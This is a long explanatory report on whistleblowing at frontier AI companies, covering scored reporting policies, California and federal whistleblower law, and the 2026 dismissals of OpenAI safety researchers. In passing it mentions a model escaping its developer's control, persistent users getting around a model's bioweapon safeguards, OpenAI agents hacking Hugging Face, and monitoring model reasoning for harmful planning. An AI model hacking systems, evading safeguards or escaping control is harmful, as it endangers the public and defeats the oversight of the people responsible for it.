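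By July 2026, the list of measures on which every company scored zero had shrunk to five. Four remained from the earlier list: long-term checks on retaliation, measuring results, rules on keeping reports, and outside certification. The fifth was secure record-keeping, for which Meta had previously earned five points. Google received partial credit for appeals, OpenAI full marks for confirming receipt, Meta full marks for training, and all four leading companies credit for protecting investigators.

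### What changed in 2026

Part of this improvement comes from OpenAI's revised policy. The first public version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), let employees report concerns to their manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous hotline. Transformer criticised it for giving little detail on how the company would protect them. The revised version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers breaches of law or company policy and serious risks to health or safety, including risks to society. It prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith.

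The campaign group AIWI found more specific commitments in the new text. OpenAI now treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples such as gaps in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. According to AIWI, the company promises to confirm receipt within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing a case. That check would still miss the poor review in December, and it falls far short of the 12 months the Future of Life Institute asks for. AIWI also couldn't tell whether the experts who review safety concerns would come from outside the company.

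Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. The institute scored the March 2026 version. Anthropic was the only company to earn full marks for anonymous reporting that lets investigators and the employee write to each other. It scored zero on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while OpenAI and Google scored ten.

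Meta is developing a similar procedure for AI risks, under which all reports will eventually reach its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. Both should understand the technical problems reported. But the chief AI officer leads the work that the reports would be about, and an employee who objects to one of his decisions may not want him to read the report.

### Why a higher score may not mean better protection

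The institute awards zero where it finds no information, so a company can raise its score by answering questions. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not respond to the 2025 survey. Meta answered in 2026, and its score more than doubled. Some of its rules may be new, but others may have existed before the institute knew about them. The zeros for DeepSeek and Z.ai likewise mean that the institute found no policy, and Z.ai chose not to answer the whistleblowing questions.

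Companies can also claim broader protections in surveys than their policies provide. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their policies protected employees who took unresolved concerns to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the strongest answer, "Full", but its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies. Anthropic also chose "Full", before publishing its policy. In 2026 the institute lowered OpenAI's score for protecting responsible disclosure to the media from ten to five, and Anthropic's from ten to zero. It may have marked the published policies more strictly than the companies' survey answers.

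xAI's answers changed considerably within months. In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that management had to approve an investigation before it could begin and that employees couldn't report anonymously. By November it was answering that investigators could act independently and that anonymous reports were possible. Over the same period, it went from listing several forms of retaliation that its policy explicitly prohibited, including dismissal and blacklisting, to listing none. Without the policy itself, outsiders can't tell which of these changes were real.

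AIWI has campaigned since 2025 for companies to publish their reporting policies so that outsiders can check them. *AI Companies*, the text of that campaign, distinguishes three levels of openness. At level 0, a company only confirms that it has a policy. At level 1, it publishes the policy, including who receives reports, how they investigate and what rights employees have. At level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as how many reports it received and what happened to the people who made them.

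When the campaign began, OpenAI was at level 1 and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI were at level 0. Anthropic has since reached level 1. One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies because the policies contain no trade secrets. That seems right for most of a policy, though a company may reasonably want to keep some details of its investigations private.

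### Whether employees trust the channels

A reporting policy helps only employees who know about it and trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One said of their company's procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

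Written policies are least effective against the kind of harm that second employee feared. A rule against dismissal won't stop a manager from giving an employee duller projects or leaving her out of meetings. Even learning about the reporting system may attract attention, since at least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. If that is common, a company could earn full marks for its training while discouraging the employees who most need it from attending.

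AIWI's interviews show that some insiders distrust their companies' reporting channels, but AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or what proportion felt this way. It also campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, so the people who agreed to speak to it may trust their employers less than their colleagues do.

A larger survey could help answer that. AIWI designed one with Coventry University for staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, with questions about what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and where they raise concerns. In June 2026 AIWI was still promising a report on the results, but it does not appear to have published one since.

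AIWI has to balance anonymity against accuracy in its survey. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI doesn't collect IP addresses, which should make frightened employees more willing to answer but also makes impostors harder to exclude. AIWI plans to detect impostors partly through trivia questions that only industry insiders should be able to answer, though a former contractor or a well-informed journalist might pass. People who feel strongly about whistleblowing are also more likely to complete the survey. AIWI does not intend to compare companies, so the report may not help a researcher decide whether to trust her own employer's reporting channel.

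### Whether the channels work

Staff may trust a reporting channel that doesn't deserve it. Outsiders could judge a channel better if they knew what share of reports were confirmed and how the careers of the people who made them turned out, but in July 2026 none of the nine companies earned any points for measuring such outcomes.

Companies in other industries publish more about whistleblowing. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases, according to AIWI. AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three, whereas the institute's ranking puts Google near the top of the AI industry. The two evaluations used different methods, but the contrast suggests that a company may not need a strong whistleblowing system to rank well among AI companies.

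A company's treatment of critics can also contradict its policy. The Future of Life Institute calls Meta's policy scores reasonable but says that Meta undermines them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Wynn-Williams. An employee deciding whether to confidentially report a concern about an AI model may take that dispute as a warning, although it concerns a published book and doesn't prove that Meta would mishandle such a report.

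The institute suggests that companies run anonymous surveys and aim for at least 70% of staff to agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". A company could publish this figure without revealing anything about individual cases. The institute also treats having few public leaks as a good sign, but few leaks, like few hotline reports, could equally mean that staff are afraid.

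## What whistleblower law protects and what it leaves out

A company can rewrite its reporting policy, and employees can do little if the company breaks it. A statute gives them rights they can enforce in court, but only if their report is a protected disclosure, which depends on who they are, what they report and whom they tell. If the employer punishes them anyway, the statute's remedies determine what they can recover.

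No single US law protects whistleblowers at all private companies. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a mix of state laws, court decisions and federal laws for particular industries. There are federal protections specifically for railway and food-packing workers, but none specifically for AI researchers.

An invented case shows how the main laws differ. A researcher at a large AI company in San Francisco tests whether a new model will help people make a biological weapon, and finds that a persistent user can get around its safeguards. The company's published safety report calls the safeguards robust. Her managers consider this fair because most attempts failed. She thinks it is misleading but can't show that the company clearly broke any law. She tells her manager, then California's attorney general, then an outside evaluator, then a newspaper.

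### California's two laws

LawAI calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, most of which have their headquarters in the state. The section protects employees who report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). Employers also may not punish an employee because they believe she has reported or may report, which helps someone suspected after an anonymous tip. A later employer may not punish her for reporting at a previous job, which is useful in an industry with so few employers.

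The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She doesn't have to be right, but there must be a law the company may have broken, and until 2026 the researcher would have struggled to name one.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, gives her one. It forbids companies that train frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of the following:

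- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The researcher can therefore argue that the safety report may have broken SB 53. SB 53's ban doesn't apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a court might decide that the company did nothing illegal. Section 1102.5 could still protect her if she reasonably believed that the report broke the law.

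SB 53 also requires AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. In 2024, Kokotajlo and Saunders complained that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures. A breach like the one they described could now violate state law, if the procedure was part of the published framework and the model was large enough.

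A separate chapter of SB 53 protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only when they come from employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The researcher qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the company's servers and happens to see the same test result probably doesn't. The engineer would have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires a suspected violation. Neither law mentions independent contractors.

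Covered employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with authority to deal with it. Both laws therefore protect the researcher's first two conversations. Neither law protects her conversations with the evaluator and the newspaper, even though SB 53 requires large companies to explain how they use outside evaluators.

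An employee's report to the attorney general may never become public, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public-records law. The attorney general may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from January 2027 must publish an anonymised annual summary of such reports.

SB 53 offers covered employees legal fees if they win and a quick remedy while the case is pending. A judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that a company broke the whistleblower rules can issue a temporary order against it, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Suppose $1 million of the researcher's shares vest each year and her lawsuit takes three years. Without an early order, $3 million depends on the verdict. An order that kept her in her job could let the shares keep vesting. Section 1102.5 adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the employee on top of other remedies,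 but that is too small to matter much to a large AI company.

SB 53 also requires large companies to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports a monthly update. Companies must show the reports to their officers and directors every quarter, but need not show a report to anyone accused in it. The law may leave a gap in military work, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with the federal government.

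### Gag clauses and trade secrets

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making any of these protected reports. This limits non-disclosure agreements but does not affect most non-disparagement agreements. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would void a clause that, like those in OpenAI's old exit agreements, stopped a former employee from criticising the company in a newspaper.

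Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, explains that SEC Rule 21F-17 similarly forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. OpenAI insiders relied on this rule in their 2024 complaint. Debevoise adds that the SEC has since put less effort into enforcing the rule.

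A rule that forbids gag clauses can be more effective than one that only makes them unenforceable. Employees who want to report a problem to a regulator may read a void clause in their contracts, believe it and stay silent. The company then has no reason to sue them, so no court considers the clause. The SEC can still act against the company over the wording itself under Rule 21F-17.

Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the test results and the prompts that defeated the safeguards may both be valuable to competitors. Section 1102.5 does not protect employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act offers some protection, as LawAI explains, by giving immunity from trade-secret claims to people who disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

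The researcher could therefore send the attorney general evidence that the safety report was illegally misleading. If she reported only a danger that broke no law, the federal immunity would not cover her, and a court might have to decide whether SB 53's ban on retaliation prevented the company from suing her. She would be safer if she described the mismatch between the test and the report and left out the prompts.

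### Securities law and Europe

Securities law protects an employee against retaliation only if she reasonably believes that the company may have misled investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report such concerns to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act offers double back pay to people whose employer punishes them for reporting, but only if they went to the SEC. Neither act lists state attorneys general among the recipients of protected reports. Staff at Google and Meta can use Sarbanes-Oxley, as can Anthropic's since the company listed in November 2026. OpenAI's staff can't rely on it while the company remains private, though they can still report suspected fraud to the SEC.

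The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (2019) protects contractors, shareholders, trainees, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules even if it is not strictly unlawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and document their tests. A misdescribed test in those documents would be easier to report as a breach than an overconfident blog post.

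Under the Directive, a worker can go directly to a designated authority without telling her employer first. She can also go public if she has reported to an authority and it takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She doesn't have to wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, that an authority probably wouldn't deal with it, or that reporting to one would expose her to retaliation.

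But most frontier AI researchers can't use these rules. A researcher in San Francisco falls under American employment law, and Google DeepMind's headquarters is in London, outside the EU.

The table shows how the law would treat the researcher's four conversations. It assumes that her belief is reasonable and, for the European row, that she works in an EU country.

| Law | Manager | State attorney general | Outside evaluator | Newspaper |
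|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Protected if she suspects a violation | Protected if she suspects a violation | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| US securities law | Protected at a listed company if investors may have been misled | Not protected; she must go to a federal body | Not protected | Not protected |
| EU Directive | Protected if she suspects a breach of the AI Act | Not protected; she must go to a European authority | Not protected, unless the evaluator runs an official channel | Protected in an emergency or if official routes fail |

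### Dangers that break no law

The researcher's position depends heavily on what the test was about. Suppose the model had instead given excellent advice on using conventional explosives in a terrorist attack, and the company had misdescribed that result. California's whistleblower laws might not protect her report, even though such an attack could kill hundreds of people. LawAI used this example to criticise an early draft of SB 53, and the final version has the same gap because conventional explosives are not on its list.

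Some states have broader laws that aren't specific to AI. According to LawAI, Illinois protects any employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. By that account, Illinois law goes beyond legal violations, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state whose law does.

Advocates want similar protection for AI staff everywhere, because legislation tends to lag behind technology. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that finds its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that fits. But an employee deciding whether to report the company beforehand can't know whether a court would agree, and so may stay silent.

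Companies have good reasons to want limits on whistleblower protection. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's model weights by hiring one of its employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it. Both risks are greatest when information goes to competitors or the public, and smaller when it goes confidentially to officials who can store it securely.

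Vague standards may also protect people who are mistaken or opportunistic. A phrase like "substantial and specific danger" doesn't settle whether a researcher or her manager is right about a risk. In the Hamburg experiment, false reports rose sharply when any report protected the employee who made it.

Supporters reply that the standard is long-standing and has limits. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal government has applied it to its own employees for decades and courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. Bullock and Arnold accept that it would probably exclude highly speculative fears. A general sense that a company is moving too fast would probably not count as specific.

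A test of reasonable belief also gives opportunists less room than a test of good faith, which can protect a sincere but careless accusation. If the researcher is wrong, a confidential report takes up some of an official's time, while a newspaper story may harm the company and reveal a secret. A reasonable compromise is therefore a fairly broad standard for reports to officials and stricter conditions for going public. The EU Directive has stricter conditions for going public, but the report must still concern a breach.

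### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would extend protection for lawful dangers to the whole country. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by the Republican Chuck Grassley, introduced it on 15 May 2025. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report either of the following:

- an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
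- an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The second part of the "AI violation" definition would help the researcher, who would no longer need to find a law the company had broken. But she would need reasonable grounds to think the company had failed to respond appropriately to a danger. The company could reply that it had studied the danger and judged the remaining risk acceptable. A breach of SB 53 alone wouldn't be enough, because SB 53 is not a federal law.

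The law would protect her if she reported to her manager, a colleague able to act on the report, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. California's attorney general should qualify as law enforcement. The law would not protect a report to the evaluator or the newspaper.

If the company punished her, she would complain to the US Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a jury in federal court. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The engineer in the earlier example stood to lose $300,000 in pay and $900,000 in shares. Double the pay would be $600,000, so her recovery would depend largely on whether a court also compensated her for the shares.

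No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. AIWI wants Congress to go further and forbid employers from impeding or discouraging reports, as Rule 21F-17 does. It also proposes early court orders against retaliation, and protection for public disclosure when other routes have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. The bill offers no financial reward, so it may not lead to the higher reporting seen under the False Claims Act.

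The bill has support but has not passed Congress. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

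The elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes first. Its best chance before then is probably to be included in the defence bill, whose final contents lawmakers were still negotiating in November. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress. Half of them are Democrats, so the change of control won't necessarily hurt it, though Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee.

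### If Congress overrides state laws

Another proposal in Congress could weaken California's existing protections. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Trahan's office said that federal whistleblower standards would replace them and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

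Under one of its own clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it covers every industry rather than regulating AI specifically. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would leave generally applicable privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws in place, and it seems likely to treat a general employment law the same way.

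But even if section 1102.5 survives, it could protect less. It covers the researcher's report partly because SB 53 makes misleading safety statements illegal. If Congress removed that ban without replacing it, she would have to find another law the company might have broken. An equivalent federal ban would preserve her protection, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law.

The authors later split the draft into several bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. After the elections, Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the frontier safety bill to override only state laws less stringent than it, according to Lau and colleagues. It may be hard to tell which law is more stringent. For example, a federal law might protect contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, but lack SB 53's early court orders. Employees might keep both protections if courts compared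 the laws provision by provision, but could lose one when they gained the other if courts compared the laws as a whole.

### Proving retaliation

An employee who made a protected disclosure must still connect it to what the employer did next. Lawson, an employee of the paint company PPG, reported a supervisor's alleged scheme to mis-tint paint, and PPG later dismissed him for alleged poor performance (National Law Review, *CA Supreme Court*, 2022). In his case, the California Supreme Court had to decide how such claims should be proved.

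Justice Kruger explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* that the employee must first show that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 uses the same two steps, and the federal bill adopts a similar test from aviation law.

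These rules are more favourable to employees than most. The law firm Proskauer predicted in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (2022), its commentary on the decision, that employers would find whistleblower cases harder to win, both before and at trial. PPG had complained that the employee's burden was too low. But employees can still find the first step difficult, because the company holds most of the evidence about why it acted.

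Timing is often the best evidence employees have of retaliation, but it can fall short even when retaliation has happened. Suppose a company normally dismisses 2% of its staff in any two months. If 100 people raise concerns, about two would lose their jobs within two months by chance. If the company dismisses three of them, one dismissal is probably retaliation. But each of the three has only a one-in-three chance of being the person retaliated against, so none could win on timing alone. If the company dismisses six, the chance for each rises to about two in three. Most employees don't know these figures and need an email or a witness instead.

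The employer's stated reason for a dismissal may also be true. Suppose the researcher copied confidential files before she went to the attorney general, and the company says it dismissed her for that. A court could look at how the company treated others who copied files. The company's explanation would be strong if it had dismissed all five of them, but would look like a pretext if it had dismissed one and warned the rest. A young company may have no comparable cases, and past warnings may prove little if her files were much more sensitive.

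In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but it would also fit a genuine complaint about her arriving in the same weeks, and outsiders can't tell which happened without the company's records. Under section 1102.5, she would also have to show that she had reasonable cause to think her objections revealed a violation of law, and an objection to a risky product may not meet that test.

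Proving that an employer fired someone for a disclosure doesn't help if the law doesn't protect that disclosure. OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for mishandling sensitive information. If the researcher in the invented case showed her test results to the evaluator without permission, her employer could openly give that as the reason for dismissing her, and she could still lose in court.

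## Individual employees who resigned, spoke out or were dismissed

Outsiders rarely see a company's records of why an employee left. They usually have to compare what the employee published with what the company told reporters, and these accounts often conflict.

In late 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics research team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its Google authors' names. She set conditions for staying. Google then said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in 2021.

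OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes the document was a pretext and that the company dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. He also says OpenAI told him exactly which action he was dismissed for. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that this made the company look worse. A specific explanation lets outsiders question whether the document was sensitive, which gives a company a reason to explain less next time.

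### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same spring. He told Fortune (2024) that he thought the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but not ready "to handle all that entails". His worries about its culture began before the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, and grew when three directors who focused on safety lost their seats afterwards. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say over what could be published. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

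Outsiders could do little to check these claims. Nobody can test a forecast until later, and testing the claim about publishing would have required knowing which papers the company had held back.

His departure produced much better evidence. By refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, he risked losing vested units that press reports valued at nearly $2 million. He had no particular secret he wanted to publish, so refusing would only preserve his freedom to criticise the company later.

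Because he refused, he could talk about the agreement, and reporters could compare his account with the company's own documents. People could see that the terms were harsh whether or not they trusted his judgement about AI. OpenAI soon dropped the threat, so he doesn't seem to have lost what he risked, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

Former employees who had signed also benefited, because they regained the freedom that Kokotajlo had risked his savings to keep. This was a volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's sacrifice benefits the whole group. But OpenAI's provision dated from 2019, and many people had left before anyone's refusal brought it to public attention.

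### Four exits between January and September 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had internally opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The Wall Street Journal made her opposition public in February. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", KFGO reported.

Outsiders can debate whether a chatbot should write erotica, but they don't have the information to judge whether she discriminated against a colleague. If his complaint was genuine, the company is right to protect his privacy by withholding the details, though doing so would also hide any use of the complaint as a pretext for dismissing her. The accusation may harm her more than the dismissal, since even a future employer who admired her objection would have to ask about the alleged discrimination.

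Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI after two years as a researcher. In a newspaper essay, she wrote of "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT and of "a potential for manipulating users". Readers can compare her warning with the advertisements OpenAI later sells and the data it uses to target them.

Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic the same week, gave readers less to compare. He had led research on safeguards and presumably knew much that the public didn't, but the sentence newspapers quoted from his letter, that "the world is in peril", required no inside knowledge.

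Hitzig and Sharma chose when to leave and what to write. As far as is known, neither gave their employer grounds to accuse them of revealing a secret. The dismissed executive had no control over when she left or how her actions were first described in public.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He had read a report by METR, an outside evaluator, on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". Days later he resigned and warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Press reports said he left before his equity vested, about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

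Coxon's warning was general, but part of it could be checked because it concerned what his colleagues believed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, as has Mikita Balesni, who wrote "I am at OpenAI" in the same post. More than a thousand staff of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for slower development. These statements support Coxon's account of opinion inside the companies, but they don't show that the estimates are right or that those colleagues thought he should resign.

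Within days of Coxon's resignation, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed slowing the most advanced AI research. The Hugging Face hack, the staff letter and METR's report had all come in the previous two months, so nobody can say how much his departure contributed. He later testified to New York City councillors in October.

### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs at OpenAI on 1 October. All three worked on safety and had argued openly for more of it. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, on keeping AI models' written reasoning readable so that people can notice when a model is planning something harmful. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the hack. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, according to the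 US public broadcaster NPR.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information published a story about the design of a new OpenAI model. Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from a Wall Street Journal account, which the Hindustan Times published in India as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The Journal's reporters interviewed the researchers and asked the company about their claims.

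OpenAI's security team called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

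About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

The disappearing messages made the dispute harder to settle, because neither the company nor the researchers can now use the phones to show whether the chats contained secrets. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation if someone steals a phone, but an investigator looking for a leak may see them as destroyed evidence.

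Greenblatt's several roles caused another difficulty, because a question that was proper for him as a contractor might have been improper for him as a campaigner. People who exchange messages every day don't always consider which role applies. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the records of the hack, so Korbak had reason to talk to him as part of his own job. Greenblatt had also drafted a proposal for AI companies to keep their models' reasoning visible. Balesni was working on a similar proposal inside OpenAI, and says he shared it with Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

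### The reasons the company gave

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He told the Journal that the company had also objected to "unsanctioned channels". This suggests its complaint was at least partly about how he talked to outsiders, not only that he did. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

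Wang says the company gave her a single, quite different reason, involving an executive's inbox. It had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did. Her phone showed both inboxes together, and in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. OpenAI's spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, but didn't say publicly what it did object to.

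Three people were dismissed at the same hour, which suggests a single decision, but the reasons they report sound like separate offences. The company may have wanted to remove three critics and looked for a reason to dismiss each, or one inquiry may have found several breaches, which managers then acted on together.

The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October. They wrote that they were not the source for The Information's story and that they had talked to outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to do the following:

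- keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company;
- keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring;
- support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside ones, with clear rules on how employees may take part.

OpenAI already had the letter. A research leader had told staff the day before that the company "strongly" agreed with its recommendations. thezvi points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for these proposals whether or not it meant to follow them. On 9 October the company said publicly that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it remained "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with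 an outside evaluator. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

None of these statements describes a specific act. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the Associated Press noted the lack of detail. When TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, OpenAI gave no direct answer, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

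| Question | Agreed | Disputed | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | OpenAI put Korbak on the team working with METR | Whether the three stayed within their jobs and kept the company's secrets | What OpenAI thinks they shared, and with whom |
| Signal | Some chats had disappearing messages | How much this counted; OpenAI says it was not the sole reason | The surviving messages and OpenAI's rules on messaging apps |
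| Wang's email access | She could open an executive's email | Whether this was the real reason for her dismissal | What OpenAI objected to, if not the access |
| The leak | OpenAI investigated it and questioned the three | Whether Greenblatt was the source, as investigators reportedly suspected | The findings of the inquiry |
| Motive | The three had raised safety concerns inside the company | Whether those concerns contributed to the dismissals | The company's records of the decision |

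The three dismissed employees told the Journal that they had never received a written explanation of what information they had supposedly mishandled, so they are denying an accusation whose content they say they don't know. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them. The company may have good reasons to keep the details from the public, since they could reveal a trade secret, expose another employee or matter in a lawsuit. But privacy is a poor reason to keep the details from the people it dismissed. Lawyers might still advise against a written explanation, because a former employee could use it in court.

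### Whether the dismissals were retaliation

The public denials are weak evidence of what happened. Understanding AI argues that if OpenAI had punished the three for their opinions, it would have strong reasons not to admit it. The researchers also have strong reasons to deny leaking, whether or not they did.

The fact that all three were prominent critics may be less telling than it seems, because critics may be overrepresented among employees who deal with outside safety groups. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 400 openly criticise its approach to safety. If it dismissed three employees at random, the chance that all three would be critics is about 1 in 2,000. But suppose only 50 employees deal with outside safety groups, and 40 of those are critics. If three of the 50 broke the rules on outside contact, and critics were no more likely than the others to break them, the chance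 that all three would be critics is about 50%.

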